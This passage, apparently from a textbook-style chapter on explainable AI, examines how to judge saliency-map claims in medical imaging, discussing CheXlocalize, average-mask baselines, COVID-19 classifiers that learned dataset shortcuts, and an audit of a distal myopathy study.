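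Removing the watermark changed the prediction in 24.5% of the images and left it the same in the rest, presumably because the horse was still visible. A count of changed predictions misses an edit that lowers the probability of "horse" from 99% to 60%. Reporting the average drop in probability next to the count would reveal this partial reliance on the watermark.

### Showing the shortcut without the object

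An experimenter can remove the suspected shortcut or show it without the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the copyright tag, erasing it from a horse photograph and pasting it onto a picture of a car. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) applied the second approach to ImageNet on a large scale. They searched a network's internal features for ones that respond to something other than the object, and checked whether the network still predicted the class for images with the feature but without the object. They report that for the harmful features they identified, the feature alone was enough to trigger the prediction. They published the images as a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier relies on these features.

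For a boat classifier, the equivalent would be photographs of empty water. These photographs are unedited, so the result doesn't depend on how the network reacts to black squares or generated grass. They need a comparison, because a classifier that must always choose one of its classes will label some pictures "boat" when no class fits. If it labels 40 of 100 photographs of empty water "boat" but only 2 of 100 photographs of empty fields, the water is very probably responsible. To measure how often the classifier needs the water when a boat is in view, one would still have to remove or replace the water in photographs of boats.

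## Judging published claims: saliency maps in medical imaging

A typical saliency figure in a medical imaging paper shows a chest X-ray with a warm-colored patch over the diseased part of the lung. Medicine is a good field for examining such figures because radiologists can outline the disease and compare the outline with the saliency map. Mistakes also matter more in medicine, since a doctor who trusts a misleading map may act on a wrong diagnosis.

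*Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* has a figure of this kind. It compares Grad-CAM maps with boxes a radiologist drew around the abnormalities, shows "a selection of results" and reports a "good correlation" between the two. A reader can't tell from this how the researchers selected the results or how often the map missed the box. The researchers could have counted the misses, since they had the boxes.

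*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on detecting tuberculosis, makes a more modest claim. It also examines only a small selection of heatmaps, but it calls this step exploratory because there were no outlines to compare the heatmaps with. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* ranks explanation methods for brain tumour scans "from visual inspection". It places Score-CAM in the top two, although Score-CAM's map for one scan marked three regions where there were two.

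### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

CheXlocalize is a collection of radiologists' outlines for ten findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. In 2022, the team that built it used the outlines to measure how well saliency maps locate each finding. They tested seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, on models that each combined 30 trained networks. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark, since experts' outlines also differ.

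The team's main measure was intersection over union (IoU). They turned each map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then divided the area shared by the two outlines by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

Here $M$ is the region from the map and $G$ is the reference region. If $M$ covers 300 pixels, $G$ covers 100, and they share 80, the IoU is 80/320 = 0.25. The second measure, the hit rate, is the share of X-rays in which the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the reference outline, regardless of the rest of the map.

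Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network did best overall, so the team compared it with the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% below theirs and its hit rate 29% below. The results varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, the map's IoU was 76% lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was 128% higher. An author could make Grad-CAM look good or bad by choosing which of these two findings to show. On hit rate, the maps did not significantly beat the radiologists for any finding.

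The maps did worse on abnormalities that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. Some of this follows from the measure and the coarseness of the maps. Suppose the smallest patch that Grad-CAM can mark covers 4% of the X-ray and a lesion covers 1%. The IoU can't exceed 0.25, even if the patch covers the whole lesion. This limit doesn't apply to an enlarged heart that fills 20% of the X-ray. The hit rate doesn't depend on the size of the patch, but a randomly chosen pixel would still hit the heart 20% of the time and the lesion only 1% of the time. The comparison with radiologists is therefore useful, and the gap between them and the maps also widened for small and complex abnormalities.

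The team scored only X-rays in which the model had correctly detected the finding, so that a map wouldn't lose points for the model's mistakes. The results therefore don't describe the maps a doctor would see when the model is wrong. Higher confidence was only weakly associated with better overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. The correlation was much stronger for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but it was based on only 11 images.

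### A map that ignores the patient

The human benchmark shows how good a map could be. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) added a low baseline in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, published in a radiology journal in 2021. They averaged the outlines of all the abnormalities in their training and validation data and used the result as the map for every patient. This average mask contains no information about the model or the individual patient's X-ray.

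They tested eight methods on two public X-ray collections, one with 10,675 images for pneumothorax and the other with 14,863 for pneumonia. They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It is 1 if a map ranks every pixel of the abnormality above every other pixel, and about equal to the abnormality's share of the image if the ranking is random. They also trained separate networks directly on the outlines or boxes.

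| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, located pneumothorax or pneumonia significantly better than the average mask. Grad-CAM did about as well as the mask on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. These diseases tend to appear in similar places, so a few maps that highlight the correct part of the lung are weak evidence that a saliency method can locate disease.

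Arun and colleagues also computed maps for networks with random weights. XRAI failed their test because its maps for the trained and random networks were too similar by the structural similarity index (SSIM). Yet XRAI located both diseases significantly better with the trained network, probably because its maps follow the outlines of regions in the X-ray, which look alike whatever the weights are, while training changes which regions rank highest. Someone who read only the SSIM result would wrongly conclude that training made no difference to XRAI.

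Guided backpropagation passed the same test on both diseases, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test on ordinary photographs. The difference may come from how Arun and colleagues set the pass mark. A method passed if its maps from before and after randomisation were less similar to each other than its maps of two randomly chosen X-rays. Chest X-rays have much the same layout, so maps of two patients may already look alike, which would make the test easy to pass.

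To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two sets of maps. XRAI had the highest SSIM, 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad had the lowest, 0.176 and 0.270. Stable maps are convenient for a hospital that retrains its model every year, but they needn't be faithful. An edge detector would be perfectly repeatable because it ignores the network altogether. If two networks have learned to use different signs of pneumonia, their maps should differ, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires explanations to be the same across models.

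They recommend using a detection or segmentation network if a doctor wants to know where the disease is. The table shows that this is sensible advice, but the outline from such a network doesn't show what a separate classifier used to make its diagnosis.

### Why a faithful map can miss the disease

Overlap with a lesion measures plausibility, since the outline shows what a radiologist considers important. Radiographers usually place a small "L" or "R" on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. If the hospital with the most pneumonia patients uses its own style of letter, a pneumonia classifier may rely on that style. A faithful map would then highlight the letter and score zero on both measures.

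A real case from the CheXlocalize study is harder to interpret. The model was very good at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the saliency map's highest-scoring pixel fell on the device in only 35.5% of the X-rays it classified correctly. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have placed the peak just beside a thin tube, or the model may have relied on something else that accompanies the devices. The team says it is difficult to know whether poor localisation comes from the model or the saliency method.

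A saliency map can also look right when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so slightly that experts had difficulty picking out the altered ones. The changes lowered a commercial prototype's accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, by 8.6% without affecting its saliency maps, so a doctor would have had no warning from them. The prototype may have relied on the same region but processed it differently, which a map of locations can't show.

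### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

The letter example is realistic. Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so every systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease. Joseph Janizek, who studied the problem, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this allows a system "to just learn to recognize datasets" and ignore the disease.

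DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this situation. They combined 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, all treated as negative, with an online collection of 408 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random positive X-ray higher than a random negative one. The AUC was above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources. On X-rays from other hospitals, it fell about halfway to 0.5, the value for random guessing.

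The researchers expected a second dataset to be safer because its positive and negative images came from one region and one research team. But networks trained on it also did very well on X-rays like those in their training data and poorly on the first dataset. In the two experiments, the AUC on outside images was between 0.70 and 0.76.

Shortcuts weren't the only possible explanation for the gap. Simpler models lost as much performance, so the problem doesn't seem specific to complex networks. The gap also remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this because images from publications might show clearer signs of the disease than those from ordinary patients.

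None of this required a saliency map, but the maps helped identify which shortcuts the networks might be using. Some highlighted the lungs, and a paper that showed only those would have had the usual reassuring figure. Others highlighted the side markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The markers differed in style between the two sources, and arrows appeared only in some of the publication images.

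The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, to turn negative X-rays into images that resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often altered the markers and the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the generated images to the new class. The changes together were therefore enough to reverse the diagnosis, but this test doesn't show whether the lungs, the markers or the borders were responsible.

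DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature at a time to distinguish between these explanations. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping random patches of the same size. In the positive image, the marker swap lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63, with an empirical P value of 0.000999. A test with 1,000 random swaps gives this value if none of them has as large an effect.

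However, the swap did not reverse the diagnosis. The log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, or from a probability of 99.995% to 98.7%. Edits to negative images in the same figure raised their scores, in one case to almost exactly even odds, but not beyond. The marker clearly influenced the network, but the network must also have used other features of these images. A reader also needs to know how often the marker matters across the dataset, which one pair of images can't show.

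The test on outside hospitals is also limited because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, some shortcuts may work everywhere. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that recognises a patient's sex will do better than chance in both without detecting the disease. An AUC of 0.76 in a new hospital may therefore still overstate what the network has learned about COVID-19.

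The study is persuasive because different kinds of evidence agree. The outside hospitals revealed a problem, the maps suggested a cause, and the edits tested it. Each step could have contradicted the one before. The markers also gave the researchers a definite feature to test, like the biopsy ink that Pfau and colleagues measured in skin photographs.

### Newer models

Researchers still evaluate newer models mainly by comparing maps with outlines. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network designed to explain its own classifications patch by patch, and uses CheXlocalize to compare the network's maps with those from three methods in the Grad-CAM family. The training set of 223,414 X-rays is large, but the measures are again IoU and the hit rate, so a better score would not rule out a shortcut.

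*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* chooses its examples better. It adapts the vision transformer DINOv2 to scans made up of many slices and compares it with a conventional 3D network. A radiologist rated 50 randomly selected maps from each of three datasets without knowing which model each map came from. For the conventional network, which the researchers explained with Grad-CAM, 37 of the 150 maps highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. Because the maps were selected at random, the true share that point to the core is unlikely to exceed 2%, at least by this radiologist's standards.

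The paper reports better results for the transformer's attention maps. But the maps it compares come from different models and different explanation methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the method made the difference. Computing both kinds of map for the transformer would help separate the two effects.

### Seven radiologists and five maps

Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, combined overlap scores, a deletion test and doctors' opinions. Distal myopathy is a group of inherited muscle diseases. The researchers built a network that merges features from the whole scan and from small patches, and trained it on 1,371 MRI images. It classified 94.8% of the images correctly.

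A senior radiologist had drawn reference outlines for only five of the images. The researchers measured the share of each map's relevance that fell inside the outline. Seven other radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, then outlined the same five images. The table shows how this share depends on who drew the outline.

| Outline | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
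| Senior radiologist | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Lowest of the seven | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Highest of the seven | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The mean share for the senior radiologist's outlines is 0.30, but the median is 0.16, because one good map raises the mean. For that map, the share ranges from zero to 0.84 among the other seven radiologists. The same radiologist's outlines gave the highest value for every map, and less than half of the area this person marked lay inside the reference outlines. This suggests that the person drew large outlines, which contain more relevance wherever it falls.

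The paper also claims that the maps picked out the most important pixels better than most of the radiologists. This claim is based on a second measure, which takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are in the reference area and calculates the share of that area they cover. The maps averaged 0.39, a higher score than five of the seven radiologists got. However, a hand-drawn outline doesn't rank the pixels inside it. One radiologist put 97% of the marked area inside the reference but scored only 0.25, presumably because the outline covered a small part of the diseased muscle. Radiologists seem to score higher on this measure if they draw larger outlines.

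For the deletion test, the researchers blurred each image in steps, once from the most relevant pixels down and once from the least relevant up. They averaged the difference between the two probability curves:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least first}} - q_i^{\text{most first}}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the predicted probability after step $i$ of $m$. The greyhound photograph with five regions would score 0.38. The average for the myopathy images was 0.002, so on average the order made practically no difference. Individual images ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, so blurring the supposedly important pixels had a much larger effect than blurring the unimportant ones in some images and a much smaller effect in others.

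Abbaspour Onari and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the classifier is robust and that deletion tests are limited. It could also mean that the maps are unfaithful. In Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study, how patches were removed determined whether the test could distinguish a good map from random order, so it would be worth repeating the test with something other than blur.

None of the radiologists agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas, and they called some maps "very broad and generic". Five said they distrusted the model and two tended to distrust it. In their comments, they sometimes treated the highlighted area as the healthy part of the muscle, although the reference outlines marked the disease, so they probably didn't all read the colours in the same way. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*,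 surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques compared. One surgeon complained that the map didn't show whether the system was confident.

If the seven people had been a random sample of radiologists, their unanimous distrust would imply, at 95% confidence, that at least 65% of radiologists would feel the same. They weren't a random sample, but the result is still good evidence that accurate predictions don't guarantee convincing maps. Having only five maps is a bigger limitation. One of the five had more than half of its relevance inside the reference outline, which is compatible with a true share of such maps anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Asking another hundred radiologists about the same five maps would not narrow this range.

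Reasons to distrust the maps also don't show that the classifier is wrong. A reader can check the paper's description of the data for shortcuts the network might use. The data include two types of MRI image, and 53% of the 778 T1 images show the disease, compared with 30% of the 593 STIR images. A rule that called every T1 image diseased and every STIR image healthy would be right 60% of the time, against 57% for calling every image healthy. Image type alone can't explain an accuracy of 95%, but the network could use it as a clue. It affects the whole picture, so a saliency map wouldn't reveal whether the network relied on it. Reporting accuracy separately for each type would be a simple check.

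### An audit of the myopathy study

Readers can ask the same six questions of any paper that supports a claim with saliency maps.

| Question | Answer for the distal myopathy study |
|---|---|
| How did the researchers choose the examples? | They showed all five images with a reference outline, so they didn't pick the best maps. The paper doesn't explain why these five had outlines. |
| Which statistics did they use? | Two measures of overlap with the outlines, and the difference between two deletion curves |
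| Which data did they use? | Five MRI images for overlap and a larger set for deletion, with a public collection of breast ultrasound images as a further test |
| Which controls did they run? | Maps from other versions of the network and from another explanation method, and deletion in reverse order. They report no random weights, average mask or random order of deletion. |
| Which intervention did they make? | They blurred pixels in order of relevance. They didn't edit a single suspected feature. |
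| What remains unproven? | That the maps show what the network uses, that the network relies on diseased muscle, and that the five maps are typical |
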